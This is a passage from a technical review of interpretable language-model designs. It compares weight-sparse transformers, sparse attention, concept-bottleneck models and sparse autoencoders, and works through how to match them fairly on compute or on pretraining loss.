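To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, then counted the circuit's edges, which are the nonzero weights connecting its units. A model's interpretability score is the geometric mean of these counts. They measured capability by pretraining loss. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with comparable pretraining loss.

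Reducing the number of nonzero weights, $L_0$, makes circuits smaller but lowers capability, whereas widening the model with $L_0$ fixed improves both circuit size and capability. The wider model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer on average. Specifying which weights are nonzero takes roughly $L_0\log N$ bits, where $N$ is the total number of weights, so a larger $N$ also gives training more possible wirings to choose from.

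What a sparse model gives up for interpretability therefore depends on how the experimenter recovers the lost capability. Adding nonzero weights lowers the loss but enlarges the circuits. Training on more tokens generally does the same. Extra width lowers the loss and shrinks the circuits, but it requires more memory and computation. Stricter activation sparsity helps up to a point, beyond which it worsens both loss and circuit size.

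How much a natively sparse model gives up also depends on how interpretability is measured. Gao and colleagues tested whether each unit in a circuit could work as a two-valued switch, which would make the unit easier to explain fully. At a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights generally passed this test more easily, although the results were noisy. By that measure, greater sparsity reduced both capability and interpretability.

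They also warn that numbers from different plots are hard to compare, because they ran their experiments at different times with slightly different settings. Some of the smaller experiments used only the simpler part of the training data, so a loss from one plot and a circuit size from another may come from models trained on different text.

Researchers have so far explored the frontier only at small scale. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while preserving interpretability, and the ICML 2026 abstract of their paper still lists this as an open challenge. In his summary, Leo Gao describes the long-term aim as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

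### Where the factor of 100 to 1,000 comes from

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of comparable dense models for both training and inference. They don't tie the estimate to a particular pair of models or break it down by cause, but their account of the engineering allows a rough breakdown.

Much of the inefficiency of natively sparse models comes from hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second on its tensor cores, which multiply dense blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion on its general-purpose cores. A sparse model's nonzero weights can fall anywhere in a matrix, so tensor cores have to multiply by the zeros too. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, they do 1,000 multiplications for each useful one. The general-purpose cores can skip the zeros but are about 16 times slower, so at peak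 speeds, using them would cut the overhead from a factor of 1,000 to about 16.

Real programs don't reach peak speeds, but Gao and colleagues found the general-purpose cores faster once fewer than 1% of weights were nonzero. They argue that some hardware penalty will always remain. A chip that fetches weights one by one needs wiring from any memory location to any arithmetic unit, which takes up space that a dense design can use for arithmetic. Nvidia's chips also support a regular pattern in which at least two of every four weights are zero, but this can at most double the speed.

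Better sparse multiplication would help training much less than inference. Each layer needs three large matrix multiplications per training step: one for the forward pass, one to pass the gradient back to the previous layer, and one for the gradient of the weights. The first two use the sparse weight matrix, but the third multiplies two dense matrices, and training needs the whole result to determine which zeroed weights should return.

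The slow start adds to this, because a linear schedule over the first half of training leaves an average of about 25% of the weights nonzero over the whole run. Even if every multiplication by zero could be skipped, the first two multiplications would need a quarter of the arithmetic they need in a dense model and the third would need the same amount, so total arithmetic would fall only by half. AdamW also stores two running averages for every weight, including the 99.9% that are zero. When Gao and colleagues tried to discard most of these averages, training got worse.

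Some of this looks fixable. Gao and colleagues also tried schedules that make the model sparse within the first few steps, and these reached a similar final loss. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the method with code that trains about three times as fast. Drori also reduced the fraction of nonzero weights exponentially, which slightly improved the loss. For a target of 1 in 500, this lowers the average fraction over training from about 25% to 8%.

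Dead neurons also take up computation while contributing nothing. Gao and colleagues report many of them and hope that better ways of restarting them will help.

Even with a perfect optimiser and ideal hardware, some loss would remain because the model uses so few connections. Nobody has measured this part separately. Gao and colleagues compared their method with an older one that learns which weights to remove through a smooth penalty, and the older method did slightly worse at every level of sparsity. Their result is therefore not easy to beat, but one failed alternative can't show how much of the remaining loss is unavoidable.

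### The tax per unit of compute, per weight and per nonzero weight

The size of the tax depends on what it is measured in. Suppose a sparse model has $N$ weights, of which a fraction $f$ are nonzero, and a dense model with $N_d$ weights reaches the same loss after training on the same number of tokens. The sparse model then uses

$$\frac{N}{N_d}\ \text{times as many weights in total},\qquad \frac{fN}{N_d}\ \text{times as many nonzero weights.}$$

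If both models run on ordinary dense multiplication, compute is roughly proportional to total weights, so the compute ratio is also about $N/N_d$. If that ratio is the estimated 100 to 1,000 and $f$ is 1 in 1,000, the sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the dense model but no more nonzero weights, and perhaps only a tenth as many.

The frontier results are consistent with this, since spreading a fixed number of nonzero weights over a larger model improved its loss. This is encouraging for anyone trying to interpret the model, because the nonzero weights are the connections they have to explain, but the total number of weights matters more to whoever pays for the training.

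The counts can be far apart, as in Drori's two-layer models, each trained on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. The totals below follow from the reported fractions.

| Width | Fraction nonzero | Nonzero weights | Total weights | Nonzero, relative to dense | Total, relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (dense) | 1 | 1.4 million | 1.4 million | 1 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 1/64 | 0.5 million | 32 million | 0.4 | 23 |
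| 3,072 | 1/200 | 1.3 million | 260 million | 0.9 | 190 |
| 4,096 | 1/500 | 0.9 million | 450 million | 0.6 | 320 |

The widest model has fewer nonzero weights than the dense one but needs about 320 times the arithmetic with dense matrix multiplication. On general-purpose cores that skip the zeros, it would take about 11 times as long per token as the dense model, assuming the H100's peak speeds. Drori gives no pretraining losses for these models, so the ratios compare them by size, not by the compute or time they need at equal capability.

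Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) report in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that Drori joined a sparse core to a dense output layer, and that this gives a better trade-off than making the whole model sparse. The dense layer would then need its own explanation, and its weights should be counted too.

### Making only the attention sparse

A much cheaper option is to leave the weights dense and limit which tokens can exchange information. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this to models that have already finished pretraining. They add a gate to each connection between two token positions. For positions $i$ and $j$, the gate $A_{ij}$ is 1 with probability $\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$ and otherwise 0, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors that attention already computes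 and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The layer's output becomes

$$\Big[A\odot\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)\Big]V,$$

so a closed gate blocks the connection completely. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the loss below a target that the researchers choose.

The target loss for OLMo-7B was 2.29 nats. Its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.287 nats, about 5% more perplexity, with only 0.44% of the attention connections left open. Splicing one SAE into a single MLP output in Gemma 2 2B raises the loss by about the same amount. GPT-2's loss rose from 3.48 to 3.501 nats with 0.22% of the connections open. Circuits in the sparser models used up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections.

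This model is far larger than any weight-sparse transformer so far, and the researchers adapted it with only a low-rank fine-tune. But they made only its attention easier to follow. Its MLPs are as dense as before, and each open connection still carries a dense vector. The drop in capability also depends partly on the researchers' choices, because they fix the loss in advance and use training to find how much sparsity it allows. A stricter target would have made the drop smaller and the attention less sparse.

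### Softmax linear units and mixtures of experts

Attempts to build more readable units into a language model go back at least to the softmax linear unit of 2022. It replaces the MLP's usual activation function with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)=x\odot\mathrm{softmax}(x),$$

which produces the suppression of weaker neurons described earlier. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the unit as increasing the share of neurons that respond to a single concept without sacrificing performance. That would make the tax close to zero, but the suppressed neurons can still carry mixtures of concepts. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, instead set all but a few neurons per layer exactly to zero, and make up for most of the lost capability with wider MLPs.

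Developers already use mixture-of-experts models to save compute, and interpretability appears to be an added benefit. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that mixture-of-experts models had more single-meaning units than dense networks at comparable loss. However, the experiments used small autoencoders on synthetic data, and the paper leaves open whether the result extends to large transformers. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) studies language models and finds that experts often specialize in narrow linguistic or semantic tasks.

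Knowing an expert's speciality doesn't explain how its many neurons do the job, though, and Korznikov and colleagues say that the active units in mixture-of-experts models remain polysemantic. These models also save compute but have more weights in total. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore be more capable than a dense model that uses the same compute, but less capable than one with the same number of weights. Neither comparison measures how much capability is lost by making the model's neurons readable.

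### Models built around named concepts

Concept-based models pass the prediction through a layer of named concepts rather than making every internal part readable. In the strictest version, the model predicts from those concepts alone. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this often lowers accuracy, because the list of concepts may leave out information needed for the task.

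The largest test comes from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, insert a concept module between an ordinary transformer and its output layer. It splits the transformer's final vector $h$ into

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,$$

where $\hat k$ is built from 33,732 named concepts, $\hat u$ from about 101,000 unnamed ones that the model learns, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left over. The output layer is linear, so each part makes a separate contribution to the score of every possible next token. In the finished 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at once.

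The module's overhead depends heavily on the model's size, and also on whether it is measured in parameters or compute. On a transformer with about 10 million parameters, the module makes up 89% of all parameters and, by the paper's formula, nearly triples the compute per token. At 5 billion parameters, it adds only about 5% to the parameters and 4% to the compute, because the list of concepts stays the same length while the transformer grows.

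Those figures don't include any loss in capability. To measure it, Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without the module and fitted the best loss at each compute budget $C$ to a power law, $L^*\propto C^{\alpha}$. For ordinary next-token models, $\alpha$ was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. Because the exponents differ, the gap in loss changes with compute, although Madsen and colleagues describe it as a small, fixed offset. The exponents alone don't give the size of the gap in nats at any budget. The slope is probably steeper with the module because the module handicaps the smallest models badly, as they suggest.

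A second fit estimates that, with unlimited parameters and data, the loss would be 1.86 nats without the module and 1.19 with it. An eventual improvement of two-thirds of a nat is hard to believe, and the uncertainty intervals overlap. It would be more informative to compare losses directly at the budgets both sets of runs share, $10^{19}$ and $3\times10^{19}$ operations, although the models at these budgets are small, and the module burdens small models most.

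At full size, Steerling-8B has no matched dense model to compare with. It averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size range from 48.2% to 67.3%. Madsen and colleagues put the compute used for these models at 2 to 16 times Steerling's. The models also differ in training data, which greatly affects the comparison. Steerling beats LLaMA2 7B on average mainly because of GSM8K, a school mathematics test, where it scores 44.4% to LLaMA2's 13.1% after a late training phase with added mathematics. LLaMA2 does better on three of the seven tests, including two of everyday common sense. Steerling is also a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens, so its reported loss of 2.72 nats is not comparable with an ordinary next-token loss.

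The leftover part $\varepsilon$ raises the same difficulty as an SAE's reconstruction error. Madsen and colleagues tried removing it so that every prediction would have to go through the concepts, but capability fell so much that they put it back. In Steerling-8B, the named and unnamed concepts make up about 88% of the total size of the contributions to the output scores, and $\varepsilon$ makes up the other 12%. The benchmark scores were measured with $\varepsilon$ included. Even a perfect account of the concepts would explain only the last step, because an ordinary dense transformer computes $h$.

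## How can the two be matched on compute?

Splicing a sparse autoencoder into a dense model raises its loss by some number of nats, while researchers usually estimate the penalty for weight sparsity as a multiple of compute. Comparing the two requires a common unit, so researchers usually estimate how much pretraining an ordinary model would need to reach the spliced model's loss.

### Converting nats into compute

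When developers train ordinary models of increasing size with one recipe, the loss falls along a smooth curve. The best-known description of it is the Chinchilla scaling law, from which Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, start their own work on sparse models:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{P}{N^{p}}+\frac{Q}{D^{q}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants that researchers fit to a set of training runs. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and the dataset become. Training takes about $C=6ND$ arithmetic operations. If the developer always splits this budget between weights and tokens in the best way, the law reduces to

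$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{pq}{p+q}.$$

With $p$ and $q$ both equal to 0.3, for example, $\alpha$ is 0.15.

Now take a dense model that reached a loss of $L_0$ with compute $C_0$, and suppose that splicing raises its loss by $\Delta$. An ordinary model would need only some smaller amount of compute $C'$ to reach the spliced loss. Solving the curve for compute at each loss gives

$$C_0=\Big(\frac{A}{L_0-E}\Big)^{1/\alpha},\qquad C'=\Big(\frac{A}{L_0+\Delta-E}\Big)^{1/\alpha},$$

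and $A$ cancels when we divide:

$$\frac{C'}{C_0}=\Big(\frac{L_0-E}{L_0+\Delta-E}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The *compute-equivalent ratio* is the pretraining compute an ordinary model needs to match the loss of the model under study, divided by the compute the model under study used. Researchers can also calculate this ratio for a natively sparse model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the dense model's reducible loss $L_0-E$ is 0.40 nats, $\alpha$ is 0.15, and splicing adds 0.165 nats. The ratio is then $(0.40/0.565)^{1/0.15}$, or 0.10, so the spliced model performs like one trained with a tenth of the compute. If $\alpha$ is 0.10 instead, the same rise in loss is equivalent to a 32-fold cut in compute.

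### How well the curve must be known

The loss increase is easy to measure. Most of the uncertainty comes from the curve, because a small error in its exponent changes the ratio a lot. The table shows the ratio for the same 0.165 nats under several invented curves.

| Reducible loss (nats) | $\alpha$ | Equivalent cut in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 10-fold |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 32-fold |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 19-fold |
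| 0.60 | 0.15 | 5-fold |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 9-fold |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 11-fold |

The last two rows give nearly the same answer as the first, although both constants have changed a lot. The three curves share the product $\alpha(L_0-E)$, which is the slope of the loss against the logarithm of compute at the dense model's position. Researchers therefore don't need to know $E$ and $\alpha$ separately if they know how fast the loss falls between the spliced and intact losses. The safest way to measure this is to train smaller models whose losses fall on either side of the spliced loss and interpolate between them. Borrowing an exponent from another paper is much riskier. *The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) reports fitted exponents of 0.041 and 0.203 for 410-million-parameter models alone, using a law with no irreducible loss. At a loss of 2.5 nats, a 0.165-nat rise would correspond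 to a 4.8-fold cut in compute with the first exponent and a 1.4-fold cut with the second.

The conversion also depends on model size. Large models have little reducible loss left, so the same rise in loss is equivalent to a larger proportional cut in compute. With $\alpha$ at 0.15, a rise of 0.165 nats is equivalent to a 2.8-fold cut in compute for a small model with 1 nat of reducible loss, but a 55-fold cut for a very large one with 0.20 nats. A ratio measured at one scale therefore can't be applied at another, even if the splice raises loss by the same number of nats.

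### The GPT-4 figure

The best-known compute-equivalent ratio comes from Gao and colleagues' 2024 work on TopK autoencoders. When they inserted their 16-million-feature autoencoder into GPT-4's residual stream, about five-sixths of the way through the model, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

This means about 10% of the compute, a ratio of 0.1. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), compares the spliced model to one trained with "roughly 10x less compute". People sometimes misread the figure as 10% *less* compute, a ratio of 0.9, which on the first curve in the table corresponds to a rise in loss of about 0.006 nats. The rise at a ratio of 0.1 is 26 times as large.

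Gao and colleagues were unusually well placed to make the conversion because their series of GPT-4-style models ranges from about a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute up to the full amount. Few people outside a large laboratory have such a series for the model they want to study.

The 10% figure would probably have been better if the autoencoder had trained for longer. It trained on 40 billion tokens but did not converge, because the researchers ran out of compute. All the experiments used contexts of only 64 tokens, which Gao and colleagues think may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. The autoencoder could do more or less damage on long documents. The 10% figure also leaves out the compute used to train the autoencoder.

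Leo Gao proposed this measure online to the developers of the Gated SAE, who raised several objections. One was that it is hard to make scaling laws precise enough, and the table above supports this. Another was that the measure needs the losses of smaller models. Gao replied that smaller models take little compute to train compared with the large one, and that many published series already include them. This is a good answer for a laboratory that trains its own series, but a public series may have only three or four sizes, sometimes trained on different data, which makes the curve between them rough.

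They also objected that the measure doesn't carry over from one site to another, because how much a splice degrades the model depends so much on where it is. Gao replied that any measure based on reconstruction has this problem, because some parts of a model carry more important information than others. One of the developers then conceded that the compute measure could be rescaled against a baseline for each site, much as loss recovered is. Rescaling helps rank SAEs across sites, but it would not help compare a dense model with a natively sparse one. That comparison depends on the absolute degradation, and a splice at an unimportant site would degrade the dense model so little that it would look better than it is.

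### What the budget has to include

To match two systems on compute, an experimenter gives both the same total budget and compares the results. The outcome depends on what the budget includes, starting with pretraining. A team can leave pretraining out if it wants to understand a dense model it already has, but not if it is deciding what to train next.

*Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) shows, for vision models, how much the comparison depends on whether pretraining compute is counted. Without counting it, making an existing dense model 50% or 75% sparse took a quarter or less of the data needed to train an equally good sparse model from scratch. With pretraining included, training from scratch took a quarter of the compute or less.

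For the dense model with SAEs, the budget must also cover collecting activations and training an SAE at every layer. A rough estimate is possible. A standard transformer with $\ell$ layers and a residual stream of width $d$ has about $12\ell d^2$ weights, not counting its embeddings. Pretraining takes six operations per weight per token, and a forward pass to collect activations takes two. One pass can supply every layer's SAE. An SAE with $Rd$ features has $Rd^2$ encoder weights, and training it takes $c$ operations per encoder weight per token. The whole addition, as a fraction of pretraining, is then

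$$\frac{24+cR}{72}\cdot\frac{D_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{D_{\mathrm{pre}}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{pre}}$ are the numbers of tokens used for the SAEs and for pretraining. With ordinary dense multiplication $c$ is about 12. Gao and colleagues wrote code that exploits the sparsity of the features and leaves the encoder's forward pass as the only dense step, which brings $c$ down to 2 at best.

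Training SAEs with 32 features per dimension on 4 billion tokens adds only 0.2% to 1.1% to the compute used to pretrain a model on 2 trillion tokens. For a model pretrained on 2 billion tokens, like Drori's two-layer transformers, the same SAE training takes 2.4 to 11 times as much compute as pretraining. SAEs for a small model might need fewer tokens, but the compute to train them is unlikely to be negligible. All the published weight-sparse language models are small, so a comparison at their scale that counted only pretraining would probably leave out most of the dense side's compute.

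Training compute grows faster than the size of the dictionary. On GPT-4, the number of tokens an autoencoder needed to converge grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features. Compute per token also grows in proportion to $n$, so total training compute grows roughly as $n^{1.65}$. OpenAI suggests that a full map of a frontier model's concepts may take billions or trillions of features. If the trend held, going from 16 million features to 1 billion would take about 900 times the compute for a single layer. Gao and colleagues note that the trend in tokens must break at some point, because each feature would otherwise have almost no training data.

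Running the system also takes compute. By the same arithmetic, an SAE encoder at every layer multiplies the compute for a forward pass by $1+R/12$, or about 4.6 for GPT-2 small with 32,768 features per layer. An auditor needs this extra compute only when reading features on a small sample of text, whereas someone who deploys the spliced model needs it for every token. A weight-sparse model has no separate encoder, but its forward pass takes much more compute than that of a comparable dense model.

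Published budgets usually leave out the search for good settings. Gao and colleagues (2025) searched for a new learning rate in every experiment on weight-sparse transformers. This search may be unnecessary for moderately sparse models, since Jin and colleagues found that the dense model's learning rate and batch size also worked best for its sparse versions. Extracting circuits takes compute as well. Gao and colleagues used 256 trial runs to retune their pruning method for each combination of model and task, or 5,120 runs for one model on all 20 tasks. Each run is short, but a fair comparison requires the same search for the dense model's circuits. It would be reasonable to give each side the same number of tuning runs.

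For a weight-sparse model, the largest uncertainty is what counts as an operation. Wu and colleagues define two counts. The *sparse count* includes only operations on nonzero weights, as if the hardware could skip every zero without extra work. The *dense count* is the compute needed to train a dense model with the same matrix sizes, which is close to what current hardware executes. When 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the two counts can differ by a factor of up to 1,000. Gao and colleagues wrote some faster sparse code but found their training set-up unsuited to it, so their runs are nearer the dense count. The dense count still leaves out some of their training time, because picking out the largest weights and activations took a significant share of each training step but involves very little multiplication.

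Experimenters should report both counts. The dense count measures the compute used today, and the sparse count gives a lower bound that better engineering might approach but, for the reasons already given, can't reach.

### What scaling laws for sparse networks add

Researchers who study sparsity for efficiency have measured its effect on loss much more systematically than interpretability researchers have. Frantar and colleagues trained 48 language models with up to 85 million nonzero weights and fitted

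$$L(S,N,D)=\big(a_S(1-S)^{b_S}+c_S\big)\,N^{-b_N}+\Big(\frac{a_D}{D}\Big)^{b_D}+c,$$

where $S$ is the fraction of weights that are zero and $N$ now counts only the nonzero ones. Sparsity affects the term for size but not the term for data. A sparse model with $N$ nonzero weights therefore performs like a dense model with some fixed multiple of $N$ weights, however long both train.

We can calculate the compute-equivalent ratio under each count from the reported multiples. The sparse count is higher than one based on the final number of nonzero weights, because these sparse models stay fully dense for the first quarter of training and reach their final sparsity only three-quarters of the way through.

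| Weights that are zero | Equivalent dense size | Training cost, dense count | Training cost, sparse count | Ratio, dense count | Ratio, sparse count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| 75% | 2.16 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| 87.5% | 2.63 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

Sizes and compute are relative to a dense model with $N$ weights and the same training data. The ratios make the sparse models look slightly better than they should, because a dense model with a better balance of size and data might reach the same loss with less compute.

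A sparsity of 75% nearly doubles the compute needed under the dense count and adds none under the sparse count. The choice of count also affects how long a language model must be trained before sparsity is worthwhile. Frantar and colleagues calculate when 50% sparsity becomes the best choice for a fixed number of nonzero weights and fixed training compute. Under the sparse count, this happens at less than 3 times the training length that the Chinchilla law recommends, and under the dense count at about 70 times that length.

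The models Frantar and colleagues trained are far less sparse than interpretability researchers want. Each halving of the density raises the equivalent dense size by less than the last: 59%, then 36%, then 22%. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, the equivalent size would level off at about 4 times the number of nonzero weights. A model with 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero would then need about 250 times as much compute as an equally good dense model under the dense count. That is within the range of 100 to 1,000 that Gao and colleagues estimate from their own models. The agreement is encouraging but rests on a long extrapolation, and Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly worse results when they cut the weights 64-fold.

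Jin and colleagues tested about 80 pruning schedules at sparsities of 20% to 80% and found that the ordinary Chinchilla law predicts the final loss if $N$ is the average number of weights over training. Dense and sparse models with the same average and the same number of tokens reached similar losses. They conclude that sparse pretraining gives the same quality for the same compute. But their code still multiplies by the zeroed weights, so at 80% sparsity it executes roughly twice the operations they count.

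The law gives an absurd answer for a weight-sparse transformer. It implies that a model with 400 million weights, of which an average of about 25% are nonzero during training, should match a dense model with 100 million weights, even if the sparse model ends with only 400,000 nonzero weights. The overhead would be only 4-fold under the dense count. The faster schedules that Gao and colleagues tried also reach a similar loss, although their average number of nonzero weights is more than 100 times smaller. At that level of sparsity, the final number of nonzero weights must matter more than the average.

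Some results seem to show that sparsity saves compute. Wu and colleagues made 500 training runs on a limited amount of text, repeating it up to 16 times. Their fitted law predicts that, with 1.3 billion unique tokens, a model with about 60% of its weights at zero can match the best possible dense model using an eighth of the training compute. The sparse model would have 0.68 billion nonzero weights, compared with 2.6 billion weights in the dense model. With more data, they estimate that sparsity cuts training compute by up to a factor of ten.

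The target in this comparison is the lowest loss that any dense model can reach on the available text. Near that limit, extra compute barely improves the dense model, so almost any method that makes better use of repeated data will appear to need little compute. If the reported saving uses the sparse count, as the paper's definition of compute suggests, it falls to about threefold under the dense count. A layer with 40% of its weights left also still gives each neuron hundreds of connections, far too many to trace by hand. The result matters for matching mainly because it shows that the amount of unique text affects the two kinds of model differently. A comparison on a small, repeated corpus could therefore favour the sparse model for reasons unrelated to interpretability.

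### Tenfold against 100- to 1,000-fold

The headline compute penalties are a factor of 10 for an SAE and a factor of 100 to 1,000 for weight sparsity. These numbers can't support the conclusion that the SAE is 10 to 100 times more compute-efficient, though that conclusion may turn out to be right.

The tenfold figure is for a splice at one layer, with an ordinary dense network before and after it, whereas the estimate for weight sparsity covers a model that is sparse throughout. OpenAI notes that explaining how the dense model computes and uses the features would take much further work. More splices make the dense side much worse. The three SAEs that Chen and colleagues inserted into Llama-3.1-8B raised its loss by at least 1.1 nats. With $\alpha$ at 0.15, that is equivalent to cutting compute about 6,700-fold if the model's reducible loss is 0.40 nats, and about 1,000-fold if it is 0.60.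 These cuts are at or above the top of the range for weight sparsity, even though only three of 32 layers are spliced. However, the curves behind them are invented, and better methods help a great deal. After low-rank adaptation, the model with three SAEs had a lower loss than the unadapted model with one.

The two figures also come from different scales and data, one from GPT-4 on 64-token contexts and the other from small models of Python code. A one-nat difference in loss corresponds to more compute for a large model, so an equally good SAE on a small model of Python code would probably have given a figure smaller than tenfold.

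A less obvious problem is that the two numbers answer different questions. The GPT-4 figure is a loss of performance. The compute has already gone into GPT-4, and the spliced model performs as if 90% of it had been wasted. The weight-sparsity figure is an amount to be spent, because a developer who wants a given capability has to pay 100 to 1,000 times as much for it. To put the SAE on the same footing, we have to ask how much more compute a dense model needs so that its loss *after splicing* equals $L_0$. If the splice always adds $\Delta$, the answer is

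$$\Big(\frac{L_0-E}{L_0-\Delta-E}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With the figures from the first example, this is 35-fold instead of tenfold. If $\Delta$ is as large as the reducible loss, no amount of pretraining is enough, since the spliced loss cannot fall below $E+\Delta$. Assuming a constant $\Delta$ may be generous, because the autoencoder would have to grow with the model to keep the same reconstruction error.

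A closer counterpart to the weight-sparse estimate is the four-layer transformer in which Bushnaq and colleagues replaced every MLP with a transcoder, which raised the loss by at least 0.32 nats. If its reducible loss is 1 nat, recovering the intact loss would take 13 times the pretraining compute for $\alpha = 0.15$ and 47 times for $\alpha = 0.10$. Compared with the 100- to 1,000-fold estimate for weight-sparse models, this would give the dense side an advantage of between 2-fold and nearly 80-fold. However, its attention layers would still be dense, and training the transcoders might take several times as much compute as pretraining a model this small, which could cancel an advantage at the low end of that range. Because the model has only 67 million parameters, training a series of smaller and larger versions would take little compute, and the assumed curve could then be replaced with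 a measured one.

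## How can the two be matched on pretraining loss?

To match the models on pretraining loss, an experimenter measures both on the same held-out text, with the same tokenizer, and adjusts one until the losses agree. This avoids the fitted curve that makes matching on compute uncertain. The two approaches may have used very different amounts of compute, so the comparison shows which model is easier to understand at a given loss, but not which approach makes better use of compute.

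Sparse training raises the loss, so experimenters usually adjust the dense model, either by making it smaller or by stopping its training early.

### Finding the point of equal loss

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) matched the two on pretraining loss by stopping the dense model's training early. Its sparse model, the ParityTransformer, has a bottleneck in front of every MLP that replaces the MLP's input with a weighted sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. An SAE rewrites activations in a similar way, but the ParityTransformer trains with its bottlenecks in place, so it has no separate spliced loss. A fixed formula computes each feature's direction from its index, so the model doesn't have to learn or store the dictionary.

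The largest ParityTransformers have 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. Mack and colleagues trained a dense model with the same backbone until its loss was within 1% of the sparse model's. Mark Henry, one of the paper's authors, also published a longer dense run. Its model card, *vanilla-large-20B*, shows the matching step by step, comparing three checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) with a ParityTransformer whose loss is 2.7957 nats.

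| Dense checkpoint, by training tokens | Held-out loss (nats) | Compared with the sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| 5.35 billion | 2.7981 | 0.0023 worse |
| 5.98 billion | 2.7764 | 0.0194 better |
| 20.0 billion | 2.5419 | 0.2538 better |

The sparse model's loss lies about 11% of the way from the first checkpoint to the second. On a straight line between them, the dense model reaches it after 5.42 billion tokens. The experimenter can interpolate interpretability scores in the same way. If two dense models have losses $L_1>L_2$ on either side of the target $L^*$, and scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the estimated score at the target is

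$$s(L^*)=s_1+\frac{L_1-L^*}{L_1-L_2}\,(s_2-s_1).$$

For circuit sizes, which tend to differ by factors, it makes more sense to interpolate the logarithm.

The model card favours the dense checkpoint at 5.98 billion tokens because its loss is slightly better than the sparse model's, so nobody can dismiss the baseline as handicapped. But if weaker models tend to look more interpretable, a dense model with a lower loss may look less interpretable for that reason alone. If the sparse model is also more interpretable than a dense model with a slightly higher loss, it is harder to attribute the result to the difference in loss. Scoring the dense checkpoints on both sides of the target loss addresses both objections and needs no extra training.

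### How exact the match has to be

Small differences in loss are easy to get wrong. If $s$ is the standard error of one model's measured loss, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' losses across passages of the test text, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}(L_A-L_B)=s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

A passage that is hard for one language model is usually hard for another, so $\rho$ is close to 1 when both models read the same passages. The card for a smaller pair of models, *vanilla-small-20B*, gives a standard error of 0.0045 nats for a single model measured on 25 million tokens. The standard error of the difference between the two models was 0.0004 nats on identical passages, compared with the 0.0064 nats expected on unrelated passages, which implies that $\rho$ was about 0.996.

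The same card also reports results from a noisier measurement, a running estimate of the loss based on 4.9 million tokens. The training program saved a dense checkpoint whenever this estimate fell below a ParityTransformer's published loss. An early version of the card called one checkpoint a statistical tie with its sparse partner, but on the full test text, with identical passages for both models, the dense model was better by 0.0195 nats. Another checkpoint, chosen to match a second ParityTransformer, came from later in training than necessary. All the corrections made the dense models look stronger.

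Whether errors of this size matter depends on what the match is for. In the longer dense run, a 1% difference in loss corresponds to about 15% more training tokens, which would hardly change most conclusions about interpretability. But a 1% tolerance is too loose for an experimenter who wants to account for the loss added by an SAE, because splicing a single SAE into an MLP output raised the loss by only 0.5% to 1.6% in the models described earlier.

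The small paired error also covers only the choice of test passages. The comparison is precise for these two particular checkpoints, but a different random seed might have led to a different loss or more readable units. To compare the training methods, an experimenter needs several seeds for each method and should report how much loss and interpretability vary between seeds.

### The 16-fold difference in circuit size

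Gao and colleagues found a 16-fold advantage in circuit size for weight-sparse transformers by comparing a pair of models matched on loss. Their full training set has 10 billion tokens of especially simple, repetitive Python code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python. They trained the tokenizer on the same data.

The experiment matches the models on pretraining loss and requires their pruned circuits to reach the same loss on each task. The standard target is 0.15 nats, at which a circuit gives the right continuation a geometric mean probability of about 86% across examples. Without a common target, one model's circuit could be smaller only because it did the task badly.

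The researchers also tried targets other than 0.15, and the sparse model's circuits stayed roughly 16 times smaller throughout, even when they had to be very accurate.

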